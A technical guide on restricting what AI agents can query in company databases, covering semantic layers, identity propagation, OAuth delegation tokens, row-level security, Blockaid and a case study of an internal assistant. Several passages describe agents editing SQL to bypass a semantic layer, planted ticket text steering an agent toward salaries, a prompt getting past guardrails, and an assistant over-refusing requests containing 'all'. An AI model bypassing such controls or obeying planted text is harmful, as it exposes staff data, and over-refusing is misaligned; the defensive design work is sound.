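The layer scored 0% because its ready-made definitions did not cover those questions, while GPT-5.3 Codex answered all of them correctly with free SQL. But the layer failed with error messages, whereas free SQL sometimes produced plausible wrong answers. The gap in coverage was easy to close in this case. After a language model wrote three additional table definitions, the layer's accuracy on all 11 questions was 98.2% with Sonnet and 100% with Codex. Free SQL also improved, to 90.0% with Sonnet and 84.1% with Codex.

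MotherDuck's *Do AI Agents Need a Semantic Layer?* (2026) reports the opposite result. In a test with about 400 questions, free SQL reached 100% accuracy when the model had written guidance with sample SQL, while the best run with a semantic layer reached 95%. MotherDuck sells a database service, dbt Labs sells a semantic layer, and each used its own setup, so neither test settles which method is more accurate.

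A semantic layer restricts an agent only if the agent has no other way to query the database. A side observation in MotherDuck's test illustrates this. In early runs, the agents got around the semantic layer about 40% of the time, with no attacker involved. They had the layer generate SQL, read the result, and then edited the SQL directly, until the testers forbade raw SQL.

Some databases can enforce this. Snowflake's *Best practices for developing and deploying semantic views* explains that a user can be allowed to query a semantic view without having access to the tables behind it. But Snowflake's Cortex Agents need read access to both, so the semantic view doesn't keep them out of the tables. Rules that restrict rows or hide columns in the tables still apply, but they don't cover sample values in the view's definition, so whoever writes the definition should use made-up values.

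The choice of dimensions matters as much as the choice of measures. Databricks' *Query metric views* describes grouping measures by any combination of dimensions when the query runs. Suppose the example company defines average salary as a measure, with department and region as dimensions. If only one of Design's five employees works in the North region, the average for Design in North is that person's salary. If employee name is also a dimension, the layer will return everyone's salary. Total sales by region still includes South, unless another rule takes into account who is asking.

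### When ready-made queries are the better choice

Suppose the company has reviewed three templates: total sales for the user's own region, average salary by department, and a given customer's tickets. Its semantic layer offers total sales and average salary, by region and department. For comparison, a third agent writes free SQL and can read all three tables.

| Question | Templates | Semantic layer | Free SQL |
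|---|---|---|---|
| How much did North sell? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is the average salary in Design? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is customer 17 complaining about? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How much did each department's staff sell in North? | No | Yes, if the layer defines the join | Yes |
| Was any sale in North more than a tenth of the region's total? | No | No | Yes |
| What does each person in Design earn? | No | No | Yes, against company policy |

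Ready-made queries miss questions like the one about large sales. The manager is allowed to see every sale recorded for North, so the answer is permitted, but nobody thought to prepare a query for it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes the same drawback in a customer service chatbot, which will wrongly block a harmless request that is unlike anything its developers expected.

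This drawback is probably acceptable in a customer service chat. Customers mostly ask about their own orders and requests, the company has no reason to trust them with anything else, and a template that takes the customer number from the sign-in token covers most of what they need. Ready-made queries also suit figures that many people rely on. Ganz and Perigaud recommend the semantic layer for board reports and audits, where a wrong number does more harm than an error message, and free SQL for exploration. Their advice favours their employer's product, but it fits how each method failed in their test.

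An analyst who explores data all day would constantly run into the limits and have to wait for someone to write and review a query for each new question. Both vendors therefore suggest using defined measures first and falling back to free SQL for everything else. With that fallback, an agent that cannot get the Design salaries from the semantic layer can write its own query for them, so the company needs the same rules on rows and columns as it would without a semantic layer.

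## Choosing the identity under which each query runs

A rule that limits the North manager to North's sales works only if the database can identify the query as the manager's. In *Getting started with our MCP Server for Oracle Database*, thatjeffsmith (2025) warns that the connection determines what the model can do, so an agent connected as a read-only user can only read, while connecting it as a "god" user calls for extreme care.

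### Four choices

Suppose the manager asks, "How much did my region sell?" The company could run the agent's query under one of four identities:

- **A shared service account** serves every employee, so it can read all three tables.
- **The agent's own account** belongs to a sales assistant and can read only the sales table.
- **The manager's identity** carries the manager's own rights, which cover North's sales and all tickets but no individual's salary.
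- **The overlap** includes only what both the manager and the agent may read. For this question, the company grants the agent the sales table.

The table shows what the agent could read while answering, even if planted text has misled it.

| Identity | Sales | Individual salaries | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | North and South | All | All |
| The agent's own account | North and South | None | None |
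| The manager's identity | North | None | All |
| Overlap | North | None | None |

A shared account is the easiest option to run. According to Oracle, companies use one to avoid maintaining the same users in two systems. A shared account is reasonable if everyone who can use the agent is allowed to see everything the account can read. Otherwise, access control for the whole company depends on the agent writing the right query, and the database's log shows the same account for every user.

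A separate account for each agent limits the damage that agent can do and identifies which agent ran a query. But the manager and the head of sales still have the same access when they use the same agent, so the manager can get South's total.

Using the manager's identity solves that problem. The company can also reuse its existing rules, which *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes as more realistic than recreating them for agents. But the agent then gets all of the manager's rights for every question, including any right to change data.

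The overlap removes the rights that the task doesn't need. If U is the set of the user's rights and G the set granted to the agent for the task, the query runs with

$$R = U \cap G$$

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a task grant similarly, as a part of the user's authority delegated under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Some products instead use the union of the two sets, which in this example would give the manager the agent's access to South's sales.

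### Passing the manager's identity to the database

The last two choices need identity propagation, which means passing the identity of the person who asked all the way to the database. It usually relies on OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without giving it the user's password. The steps are:

1. **Sign-in.** The manager signs in with the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. The assistant receives a signed token that identifies the manager.
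2. **Exchange.** The assistant sends this token and its own credentials to the identity provider and gets back a token for the database.
3. **Connection.** The program that connects to the database sends the new token along with the agent's SQL. The model doesn't need to see the token.
4. **Session context.** The database checks the token and stores the manager's identity and roles as values for the current session.
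5. **Rule.** A rule on the sales table reads those values and limits the query to North's rows.

If the model forgets the WHERE condition, the query for total sales now returns 400,000 instead of 1,000,000.

Step 2 can produce two kinds of token. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguishes impersonation, where the database cannot tell the assistant from the manager, from delegation, where the assistant keeps its own identity. A delegation token for the example could contain these fields:

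```json
{
  "sub": "north.manager@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" },
  "aud": "company-database",
  "scope": "sales:read"
}
```

In a delegation token, "sub" identifies the person whose rights apply, "act" identifies the program acting for that person, "aud" identifies the system that should accept the token, and "scope" limits the token's use. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation because a token with both identities lets auditors link the program to the person. The database also needs both identities to work out which permissions the person and the program share.

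The scope in this token is "sales:read", which leaves out the restriction to North's sales, so the token cannot replace the rule in step 5. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes a similar loss, in which permission to send one summary to Alice becomes permission to send mail, and then only a check that the token is valid.

The agent's own SQL must not be able to change the session context. Otherwise, planted text could get the agent to write a query that first changes the user to the head of sales.

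Many MCP servers don't authenticate callers properly. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 study of 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Oracle Deep Data Security

Oracle Deep Data Security builds these steps into Oracle's database. *Oracle Deep Data Security Guide* (Sacheth, 2026) describes how an application attaches two tokens to its connection. One identifies the user and lists the user's roles, and the other authorises the application to use the database. The database checks that a trusted identity provider signed both tokens, that the second is meant for this database, and that neither has expired. It then replaces the connection account's rights with the user's.

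A rule, which Oracle calls a data grant, can read the resulting context. This one would give regional managers their own region's sales:

```sql
CREATE DATA GRANT hr.own_region_sales
  AS SELECT ON hr.sales
  WHERE region = ORA_END_USER_CONTEXT.hr.staff_context.region
  TO regional_manager;
```

The company has to define "staff_context" and write the code that fills in the region. According to Oracle's *End-User Security Context*, only authorised code can set such values.

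An agent can work purely on the user's behalf or combine the user's rights with its own. Sacheth describes the combined option inconsistently. One passage gives the user "the combined privileges" of user and agent, which suggests a union. Another restricts the application to what its roles permit, even if the user has broader access, which suggests an overlap. Oracle gives an example of the union, in which the agent combines a sales representative's own customer data with a product catalogue that only the agent can read.

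The database turns on any role granted to the application for everyone who connects through it. This is harmless for a role that can only read a catalogue, but a role that can read all sales would give the manager South's figures. Before relying on the boundary, a company should test it with a user who is allowed to see South's figures and an agent that is not.

Computing the average Design salary requires a different mechanism, because the manager cannot read the individual salaries. Deep Data Security lets an application turn on an extra role for a single query. In Oracle's example, a marketing manager gets a product's total sales without access to individual orders. But the extra role can read every order, so the company has to write the query that uses it. If an agent could run its own SQL under a similar role for salaries, it could list what all five people in Design earn.

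Sacheth claims that the mechanism "can't be bypassed", since a session needs both tokens and the database credentials. But the guide also says that these rules apply only to application users, while other controls still govern database users such as administrators. Oracle adds that companies can exempt older applications. The rules would not apply to an agent that logs in through an exempt account.

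Oracle also demonstrated the product at its own event. Gayton (2026), in *Oracle puts database security controls beneath AI agents*, reports that an indirect prompt got past an application's guardrails and exposed salaries, but failed once the database enforced the restrictions. Database enforcement should block such a prompt when the user has no right to see the salaries, but it would not protect data that the user is allowed to read.

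### Oracle's MCP servers

The Database Tools MCP Server, which Oracle released in May 2026, can pass on the user's identity even when everyone shares one database user. Oracle A-Team's *End to end identity propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* works through an example with three expense claims. Three people ask the same question, and the same tool runs the same SQL:

| Person | Claims returned | Bank account numbers |
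|---|---|---|
| Alice, an employee | 1, her own | Masked |
| Bob, a manager | 2, awaiting his approval | Masked |
| A finance user | 3 | Visible |

If the identity is missing or unknown, the rule returns no rows. This is the right default because a fault in passing the identity along then hides data instead of exposing it.

The tool in this example runs a fixed query. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* documents the propagated values for custom SQL tools and SQL reports. *Who is using your Oracle data (AI!), and how to secure it!* (thatjeffsmith, 2026) mentions a built-in "run-sql" tool for queries that a model writes. A company that plans to use "run-sql" should check that it also propagates the user's identity.

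Oracle's *Database Tools MCP Servers* lists two server settings for the database connection, which can use either the logged-in user's identity or its own. If it uses its own, the account's rights are the same for everyone, and only rules that read the propagated values can treat users differently.

Another Oracle product, the MCP server for its Autonomous AI Database, lets an agent do anything the database permissions allow, not only run SELECT statements, according to Oracle's *Security*. If the manager is allowed to correct North's sales records, an agent using the manager's identity may be able to change them while answering a question.

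### Snowflake and Microsoft

Snowflake's *Use Cortex Agents and MCP servers in an app* documents an overlap more clearly, for agents that belong to an installed app. Each tool call needs two permissions: the user must have the right to use the data, and the customer's administrator must have allowed the app to access it on its callers' behalf. If the administrator allows this only for the sales table, the app's agent cannot read the company's tickets, even though the manager can.

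Restrictions in a chain of such calls "compose by intersection", so each call can only narrow access, unless a tool runs with its owner's rights. For example, a stored procedure (a program kept in the database) can switch to its owner's identity and read data that the manager cannot. This could be a safe way to return an average salary, but a procedure that accepts any SQL would let the caller read everything its owner can.

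Before September 2026, Snowflake rejected an agent's whole run if the user's role lacked access to any of the agent's tools. Snowflake now runs the agent with the remaining tools and reports a warning for each one the role can't use. This makes it easier to share one agent among people with different access rights, but an application that hides the warnings may present an incomplete answer as complete.

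Microsoft describes connecting an agent built in its Copilot Studio to Snowflake so that every query runs as the signed-in user instead of a service account. This is the third of the four choices, using the manager's identity, and any further limits on access for the task have to be set elsewhere.

### Rights for one purpose and a short time

Running a query with only the rights that the user and the agent share restricts it more when the agent's own rights are limited to its task. A company can grant those rights by purpose, giving the agent the sales table for "report regional sales" and the tickets for "summarise complaints". An agent summarising complaints then can't read salaries, even if the person who asked for the summary can.

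This fails if the agent states its own purpose, because a document that misleads the agent can also change the purpose it states. An attacker could plant a ticket instructing the agent to request access for a "salary review", and a system that accepted that purpose would return the salaries of anyone the user may look up. Zhou and Zhang argue that a document an agent reads may supply facts for a decision but must not grant authority.

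The application can set the purpose, for example when the manager presses a "Summarise tickets" button. This is the most reliable method, but it covers only tasks a developer has foreseen. In an open chat, the user could confirm the purpose, though people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

As with scopes set for each task, a separate model could choose the rights from the user's request alone. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that choose a token's scope by how well it matches the task, then use cryptography to stop anyone from widening it later. The cryptography does not correct a scope that was wrong from the start. But if the query runs with only the overlap between the chosen rights and the user's own, too broad a scope cannot give the agent more rights than the user has.

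A time limit is simpler to enforce. Jones suggests limiting both the scope and the lifetime of delegated tokens, and one example token lasts a minute. Oracle describes a lifetime of about an hour as typical. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token can be used, but it does little against a misled agent, which could read the five Design salaries in one query.

Cancelling rights early is harder because, under the standard that Jones describes, exchanging a token creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Suppose the manager's assistant gets an hour-long database token at 10:00 and the company closes the manager's account at 10:05. The token may still work until 11:00 unless someone has built a way to cancel it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes invalidating active tokens along the whole chain of agents when monitoring detects suspicious behaviour.

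### When a query runs under the wrong identity

Opening a database connection takes time, so applications keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If the application doesn't clear the session context after the head of sales uses a connection, the manager's next query on that connection may run with the head of sales's rights. The manager then occasionally gets South's figures, usually when the system is busy. A test with one user will miss this, but two users taking turns on a pool with a single connection should reveal it.

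Oracle's drivers send the user's context with every SQL request, and the database removes the old context when the application releases the connection. Earlier in the path, however, one user's identity can still carry over to the next user. In the expense example, the program on the user's computer stores the sign-in token, and Oracle A-Team tells testers to clear it before the next person signs in.

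Scheduled agents run without a user. If an agent prepares a sales report every night, a rule that returns no rows without a user will hide all the sales, and the agent may report that there were none. Giving the agent its own identity with a narrow role is better than storing someone's token or going back to the shared account. Oracle's example is an inventory agent that can read what it needs to predict restocking but no customer data. According to Alation's *Roles and Permissions*, programs that connect without a user get the role that someone assigned when registering them, so a person still has to review that role as the job changes. If each regional manager should receive different figures, the job has to run once for each manager, with that manager's restrictions.

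A request that passes through a chain of agents can lose the original user's identity. The manager's assistant might call an analysis agent, which calls a database agent. If one of them connects with its own credentials, the database applies that agent's rights. The log then shows the agent's name instead of the manager's, and different users get identical answers to questions about "my region".

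A token can list earlier agents in the chain, but Jones specifies that they are "informational only" and must not affect access decisions. The database bases its decision only on the user, the current agent and the token's other top-level fields. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a draft that is not yet a standard, proposes ways to preserve and check the whole chain. Even a complete chain does not limit what the agents do together. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents each allowed one purchase can make two between them.

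The last failure occurs even when the identity is correct. Suppose the manager used to work in human resources and nobody removed the old right to read salaries. The manager may never have used that right since, but an agent trying to answer a question can find the salary table and read it within seconds. IDS Alliance's *When your Snowflake AI agent can query everything you can query* describes this risk for roles with broad read access that nobody has narrowed.

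The database reports no error, because the query is permitted. The clearest sign is a log entry showing that an account has read a table it hadn't used in years. Before connecting an agent, the company can compare each person's rights with the tables they have used and remove the rights they no longer need. Until then, a task grant that covers only sales would keep the agent from reading the salaries.

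## Attaching the rules to rows and columns

Once the database can identify a query as the North manager's, it needs a rule about what the manager may see. An administrator can attach that rule to the tables, and the database then applies it to every query that reads them.

### Why a rule on data covers queries nobody foresaw

However an agent words a query, the answer has to come from stored rows. If the query receives only the rows that the user may see, then all its joins, conditions and nested queries work on permitted data. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, express this as a formula. If D is the whole database, Dᵤ the part that the user may see, and Q the user's query, the system runs a modified query Qₛ such that

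$$Q_s(D) = Q(D_u)$$

The formula sets no condition on Q, so checking Dᵤ also checks the effect of every query, including those nobody has written yet. If the rule applied to queries instead, someone would have to check each Q separately.

An agent may run dozens of queries to answer one question, so it also matters whether the answers together can reveal forbidden data that no single answer does. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2007), in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, prove that they cannot if each answer depends only on data the policy allows. Under that condition, every query gets the same answer from two databases that differ only in forbidden data, so any calculation on those answers also gives the same result.

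The proof also covers users who pool their answers, when the data is forbidden to all of them. It does not cover someone who changes the data between queries, or secrets that can be inferred from permitted data, such as a salary that the manager can work out from averages.

### A policy for the North manager

A column grant that leaves out the salary column protects the Design salaries but also blocks queries for their average. PostgreSQL rejects any query that uses the column, even one that only sorts by it. *Fine Grained Authorization Through Predicated Grants* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and Sudarshan) proposed grants with a condition attached, which could cover single cells. Oracle's data grants have a similar form.

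A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, so it can return selected rows or a calculation. A view with the average salary for each department lets a manager read the averages without any right to the salary column, which a column grant could not do. This works because PostgreSQL normally checks access to the underlying tables against the view owner's rights. As with a reviewed template, the agent cannot use the view to request an average over one chosen person.

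A view can have a bound parameter, a value that the database fills in for each user. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2007) show a view that returns a doctor's own patients by comparing the doctor's login with the current user, so one definition serves every doctor. Some databases also offer secure views, which apply the view's conditions before a user's query can read the rows.

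A column mask replaces values with a placeholder, such as NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. If the mask changes only the output, as in SQL Server's dynamic data masking, a query can still filter on the real values, so a search for Design staff who earn more than 80,000 reveals who they are. Masking the values before the query uses them prevents this but can produce wrong answers.

Wang and colleagues show this with a table of five customers. The query lists all of them and then removes those aged 25 or over, which should leave only Jack, who is 21. Nick is 34, but the policy hides his age. A comparison with a hidden value never succeeds, so the query wrongly keeps Nick in the answer. If the company masked salaries this way, a similar query for Design staff who earn 55,000 or less could return all five people instead of three.

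Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies the condition for each user. Together with a column grant and a view, it is enough for the manager's whole policy. In PostgreSQL it could look like this:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO regional_manager;

GRANT SELECT (emp_id, name, department, region)
  ON employees TO regional_manager;

CREATE VIEW department_salaries AS
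  SELECT department, AVG(salary) AS average_salary
  FROM employees GROUP BY department;
GRANT SELECT ON department_salaries TO regional_manager;

GRANT SELECT ON sales TO regional_manager;
ALTER TABLE sales ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_region ON sales
  FOR SELECT TO regional_manager
  USING (region = my_region());
```

The company has to write the function `my_region()`, which looks up the region of the person identified in the session. A common PostgreSQL method stores the user's identity in a custom setting, but this is unsafe here because the agent's own SQL could change the setting.

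Now suppose the agent looks for the people who made an above-average sale:

```sql
SELECT e.name
FROM employees e JOIN sales s ON s.emp_id = e.emp_id
WHERE s.amount > (SELECT AVG(amount) FROM sales);
```

For the North manager, the database runs the equivalent of this:

```sql
SELECT e.name
FROM employees e
JOIN (SELECT * FROM sales WHERE region = 'North') s
  ON s.emp_id = e.emp_id
WHERE s.amount > (SELECT AVG(amount)
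                  FROM (SELECT * FROM sales
                        WHERE region = 'North') n);
```

The condition now applies in both places where the query reads the sales table, including the nested query. If the agent asks for South's sales, the database looks for rows whose region is both South and North, and finds none.

Query rewriting enforces access rules by adding conditions to a query before it runs. Byun (2004), in *Access Control by Query Modification*, traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong. In Oracle's Virtual Private Database, which Byun also covers, an administrator attaches a function to a table. When someone queries the table, the function returns a condition, and the database adds it to the query. A company could build a rewriter outside the database, but the rewriter would have to interpret SQL exactly as the database does, and many text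 filters fail to do this.

### When a filtered answer is wrong

The manager asks, "How much did the company sell?" The agent writes a correct query for the sum of all sales, but the database adds the condition on the region and returns 400,000. The agent reports this as the company's total, although the actual total is 1,000,000. The rule protects South's figures, but nothing in the result shows that rows are missing.

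Other questions go wrong in the same way:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the company sell? | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Which region sold the most? | South | North |
| What share of sales came from North? | 40% | 100% |
| How much did South sell? | 600,000 | No value |

In *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (2004), Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues distinguished two ways to treat such queries. In the Truman model, the system silently changes the query so that it covers only permitted data. The name comes from the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero takes a staged town for the real world. In the non-Truman model, the system either answers the query as written or refuses it, so it would refuse all four questions in the table.

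Kanza and colleagues illustrate the Truman model with a student, Alice, who asks for the highest grade in her database course. The system returns her own highest grade, and she may conclude that she is the best in the class. Alice wrote the query herself and might wonder about the answer, but the manager sees only the agent's sentence, not the query.

Wang and colleagues set out three criteria that separate these problems. A method is secure if its answers don't depend on forbidden data, and sound if everything it returns would also be in the unrestricted answer. It is maximum if it returns as much as the other two criteria allow. Without this last criterion, a database that always returned nothing would pass. Row-level security is secure for the company total but not sound, because 400,000 is not part of the correct answer.

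The company could give the manager a view named `my_region_sales` and no direct access to the `sales` table. A query for the total of `sales` then fails with an error, and the view's name indicates that its total covers only one region. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Blockaid*, object to this approach for web applications because programmers have to work out which view to use for each query. The objection seems weaker for an agent, which can read the list of tables and views before it writes a query. The agent may still overlook the view's name and present the regional total as the company's.

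### Deciding whether permitted views can answer a query

A non-Truman system needs a test for queries it has never seen. Suppose the manager may see North's sales and every column of the employees table except salary, each defined as a view. The agent asks for the sales that Design staff made in North:

```sql
SELECT SUM(s.amount)
FROM sales s JOIN employees e ON e.emp_id = s.emp_id
WHERE s.region = 'North' AND e.department = 'Design';
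```

The query refers to the full tables, but the two views contain everything it needs. The system can accept it.

The system has to refuse the query for the company's total sales because the answer depends on forbidden data. Two databases could have the same employees and the same North sales, but 600,000 in South sales in one and 700,000 in the other. The permitted views would show the same data for both, but the query would return 1,000,000 on the first and 1,100,000 on the second.

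Database researchers call this test query determinacy. A query Q passes if, for every two possible databases D₁ and D₂,

$$\text{if } V(D_1) = V(D_2) \text{ for every permitted view } V, \text{ then } Q(D_1) = Q(D_2)$$

Rizvi and colleagues used a related test, in which a query is valid if it can be rewritten using only the permitted views. The rewritten query must return the same results as the original, either on every possible database or only on those that match what the views currently show. Zhang and Mendelzon study the second version in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*. It accepts more queries because the results may differ on databases that the user already knows to be impossible.

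No program can carry out the general test correctly for all SQL. If a role may see no data, its query passes only if the answer is the same on every possible database. A query that only selects rows from tables returns nothing on an empty database, so it passes only if it returns nothing on every other database too. A correct checker would therefore have to determine whether any database makes such a query return rows. But SQL can express any condition of first-order logic (statements built from "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists"), and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can always determine whether some finite structure satisfies a first-order statement.

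Zhang and colleagues note in the Blockaid paper that determinacy is undecidable even for conjunctive queries, which essentially only join tables and compare values for equality. Researchers have found decidable special cases, but Zhang and colleagues consider them too limited for web applications.

Practical systems therefore accept a query only when they can prove it is safe. They will refuse some permitted queries, but no forbidden query gets through if the proof method is sound. Rizvi and colleagues built their checks from inference rules that derive valid queries from the permitted views, and proposed running the checks inside the database's query optimiser. Blockaid uses general-purpose logic solvers instead.

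### How Blockaid checks a query

Blockaid is a program between a web application and its database. It applies the determinacy test to each query and either forwards the query unchanged or returns an error. The policy is a list of views, which can contain the current user's number as a bound parameter. It works as follows:

1. When a web request starts, the application sends Blockaid the user's number.
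2. For each query, Blockaid looks in a cache for an earlier decision that also covers this one.
3. If there is none, it asks several solvers to look for two databases that agree on everything permitted but give different answers to the query.
4. If a solver proves that no such pair exists, the query goes to the database. If a solver finds a pair, or if all of them run out of time after five seconds, Blockaid refuses the query.
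5. Blockaid keeps the query and its result until the request ends, and uses them in later decisions.

The last step allows many queries that would be rejected on their own. For example, say the policy lets users see sales for the region where they work, according to the employees table, and the manager is employee 7. If the agent requests North's total first, Blockaid rejects the query because employee 7 works in South in some possible databases. If the agent first looks up where employee 7 works and gets "North", Blockaid can rule out those databases and allow the query for the total.

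Blockaid doesn't issue queries, so it can't avoid this detour by looking up the manager's region itself. Its decisions depend only on the policy, the query and the data the application has already received, because a refusal that depended on hidden data could reveal something about that data.

Zhang and colleagues tested Blockaid on three existing applications: the social network diaspora\*, the online shop Spree and the course manager Autolab. With cached decisions, it added 2–12% to the median time for loading a page. Three of the 15 pages show how much depends on the cache:

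| Page | Without Blockaid | Decisions cached | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple post in diaspora\* | 169 ms | 174 ms | 2.5 s |
| A past order in Spree | 164 ms | 173 ms | 39 s |
| A grade sheet for 51 students in Autolab | 474 ms | 504 ms | 72 s |

The order page was the worst case, up to 236 times slower without the cache. The cache works well because Blockaid generalises each decision before storing it, and a web application repeats a limited number of such patterns. In the paper's calendar example, one user's request produces the rule that anyone who has been shown to attend an event may view it.

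An agent repeats queries less often, so it would miss the cache more. That may be tolerable, since a check often takes hundreds of milliseconds and a language model usually takes longer to write the query. Refusals are a bigger problem. Blockaid is designed on the assumption that forbidden queries are rare because developers have removed most of them in testing. It does not cache refusals, and its solvers are much better at proving a query safe than at finding a counterexample, so an agent that keeps trying forbidden queries may wait the full five seconds each time.

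Blockaid also supports only part of SQL. It does not support GROUP BY, which agents use for questions such as "sales by department". It checks a sum as if the query returned every value being added. This works for North's sales, because the manager may see each sale. If it treated averages the same way, it would refuse a query for the average Design salary, even though company policy allows it.

In the tests, Blockaid refused no permitted queries, but the researchers had first changed 19 to 96 lines of code in each application, partly to avoid unsupported SQL. An agent's queries would be more varied, so this result probably doesn't apply to agents. Blockaid also treats everything the application fetches as visible to the user. This is strict for web applications, which often fetch a record before checking whether to display it, but it is right for an agent that reads every result.

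### Getting a policy out of an existing application

Someone has to write the views. One of the Blockaid researchers spent about a month writing 84 views for Spree. Most of the work was finding out what the application was supposed to allow, because nobody had written it down in one place.

Some of the same researchers later built Ote, the tool that extracts policies by running an application repeatedly with varied inputs, and presented it at a systems conference in July 2026. In the grade-sheet program from the start of this topic, one query checks that the user is an instructor and another fetches the grades. Ote's aim is to turn such a program into views like these:

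```sql
SELECT * FROM roles WHERE user_id = MyUserId;

SELECT g.*
FROM grades g JOIN roles r ON r.course_id = g.course_id
WHERE r.is_instructor AND r.user_id = MyUserId;
```

The rule on grades now requires the user to be an instructor. Even if an agent skips the check that the program made first, it gets no grades for a course it isn't allowed to see.

Zhang and colleagues applied Ote to diaspora\*, Autolab and The Odin Project, a site for learning web development. Each extraction took less than five hours of computing time, not counting setup and review. The extracted policies had 134, 144 and 24 views, respectively. The researchers' own earlier policies for diaspora\* and Autolab had 66 and 37, partly because people simplify conditions that don't seem to matter for privacy.

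Some of the simplifications caused errors in the handwritten Autolab policy. It let course assistants see five types of records from disabled courses, which only instructors should see, and it didn't let instructors see all the attachments in their courses. While reviewing the extracted policy, the researchers noticed that no view of student submissions contained the condition that protects exams. They had misconfigured a software library years earlier, and the application had silently stopped enforcing that condition.

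An extracted policy will reproduce the application's mistakes, so a person has to review it before a database enforces it. The reviewer can also simplify the policy. In diaspora\*, 39 views concerned user profiles, which are mostly public. After the researchers added four broader views, Ote removed 36 of the 39 as redundant.

Ote supports only applications written in Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, and extracts rules only for reading data. It can also miss conditions on the queries it finds. It is useful for agents mainly because the policy it extracts describes what each user can already see in the application. An agent limited to a reviewed version of that policy could answer new questions without giving the user access to new data.

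### Reusing the application's own permission rules

A company can also keep its rules in the application and route the agent's requests through them. Evil Martians, a software consultancy, did this after its internal assistant, Ocean, revealed peer-review scores and feedback. Platonov and Turner reported in August 2026 that the team found the leak in a test with demonstration data, after the chief executive asked whether Ocean exposed the reviews. The team asked Ocean for the scores and feedback without planting any text or trying to trick the model.

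The application already had rules in Ruby code about which records each employee could see. Ocean's SQL went to the database without passing through them. The team considered several remedies:

- It could stop Ocean from writing SQL, but then Ocean could no longer answer open-ended questions about projects and staff.
- Views or database roles would have duplicated rules that already existed in Ruby. The application also runs on SQLite, a database without user roles or row-level security.
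- Adding the rules to arbitrary SQL would have made privacy depend on a query rewriter that the team had written itself.
- The team built a prototype that generated a separate lookup tool for each rule. It worked, but the team found it harder to audit than the rules it protected, and deleted most of it.

In the final design, Ocean can read a table only if the table's policy contains a declaration for Ocean, so a new table is inaccessible to it until someone adds one. The declaration specifies which rows and columns Ocean may return and includes notes to help the model. For peer reviews, users get only the current assignments in which they are the reviewer, and only six columns, which include the due date but not scores or feedback.

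Ocean then has two ways to get data. It can write free-form SQL for tables the user may see in full. A parser finds every table in the query, and the tool rejects the query if any of them is restricted. For restricted tables, the model calls a different tool and gives it a table, some columns, exact values to match, a sort order and a limit. The application builds the query from these and adds the rule for the current user.

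When the team repeated its test, Ocean returned two assignments without scores or feedback and explained what it could not show. This protection holds even if the model ignores its instructions, because the model never receives the forbidden values.

Restricting data this way makes it harder to analyse. In the example company, managers may read all tickets, so a manager's agent could write any SQL query on the tickets table. The sales and employees tables would both be restricted. To answer "How much did my region sell?", the agent would have to fetch North's sales and add them up itself, because the tool for restricted tables does not calculate sums. It could not get the average salary in Design unless a developer built something extra.

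Questions that mix open and restricted data also take more steps. In one example from the account, Ocean needed six tool calls to find which projects the user shared with the people they have to review, where a single join would have been enough before. Ocean also became too cautious for a while and refused requests with words such as "all" or "everyone". The team fixed this by explaining in the prompt that "all" means all the rows the user may see.

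The application's own database connection can still read everything, so the boundary depends on the code around it. The free-SQL tool depends on its parser to find every table. That parser uses PostgreSQL's grammar while the database is SQLite, so the team limits Ocean to a tested subset of SQL that both accept. This is a reasonable choice for an internal tool on a database without row-level security. On PostgreSQL or Oracle, rules inside the database would also cover queries that reach it by another route.

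Evil Martians sells consulting, and one of its developers created the permission framework that the design relies on, but its account is unusually specific about what went wrong. The team also protected data outside the query by encrypting the written feedback, keeping sensitive fields out of the audit history, and adding an automatic test that fails if someone puts a registered sensitive field on Ocean's list of permitted columns.

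### How row rules go wrong

The most basic failure is a table without a rule. In PostgreSQL, an administrator has to turn on row-level security for each table. Until then, every role with the right to read the table gets all its rows. Once it is on, ordinary users get no rows unless a policy allows them. Suppose someone copies the sales table before a risky update and grants managers access to the copy. Row-level security is off on the copy, so managers can read every row, and an agent that lists the available tables may well use it. Audit logs and summary tables can expose the same data.

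PostgreSQL never applies row-level security to superusers or to roles with the right to bypass it. It also exempts a table's owner unless an administrator forces the rules on the owner too. Applications often connect with the account that created their tables, so a company can write a correct policy and see no effect. A company can avoid this by giving the agent's connection a role that owns nothing and has no administrative rights.

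Functions that run with their owner's rights can also get around the rules. If an administrator wrote one to return total sales for any region, the manager's agent can call it for South. Views carry the same risk, because PostgreSQL by default applies the row rules of the view's owner to the tables underneath. The view of average salaries depends on this behaviour to read a column that the manager cannot. But a view of sales by region, created by the owner of the sales table, would show the manager South's total. Since version 15, PostgreSQL has had an option that makes a view use the caller's rights.

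Adding a rule can widen access, because PostgreSQL normally shows a row if any one of a table's policies allows it. Suppose the company adds a policy that lets everyone see the sales they made. A North manager who once made a sale in South can now see that sale, and the agent's total for "my region" will be wrong if its query doesn't filter by region. An administrator who wants every condition to apply has to mark the additional policies as restrictive.

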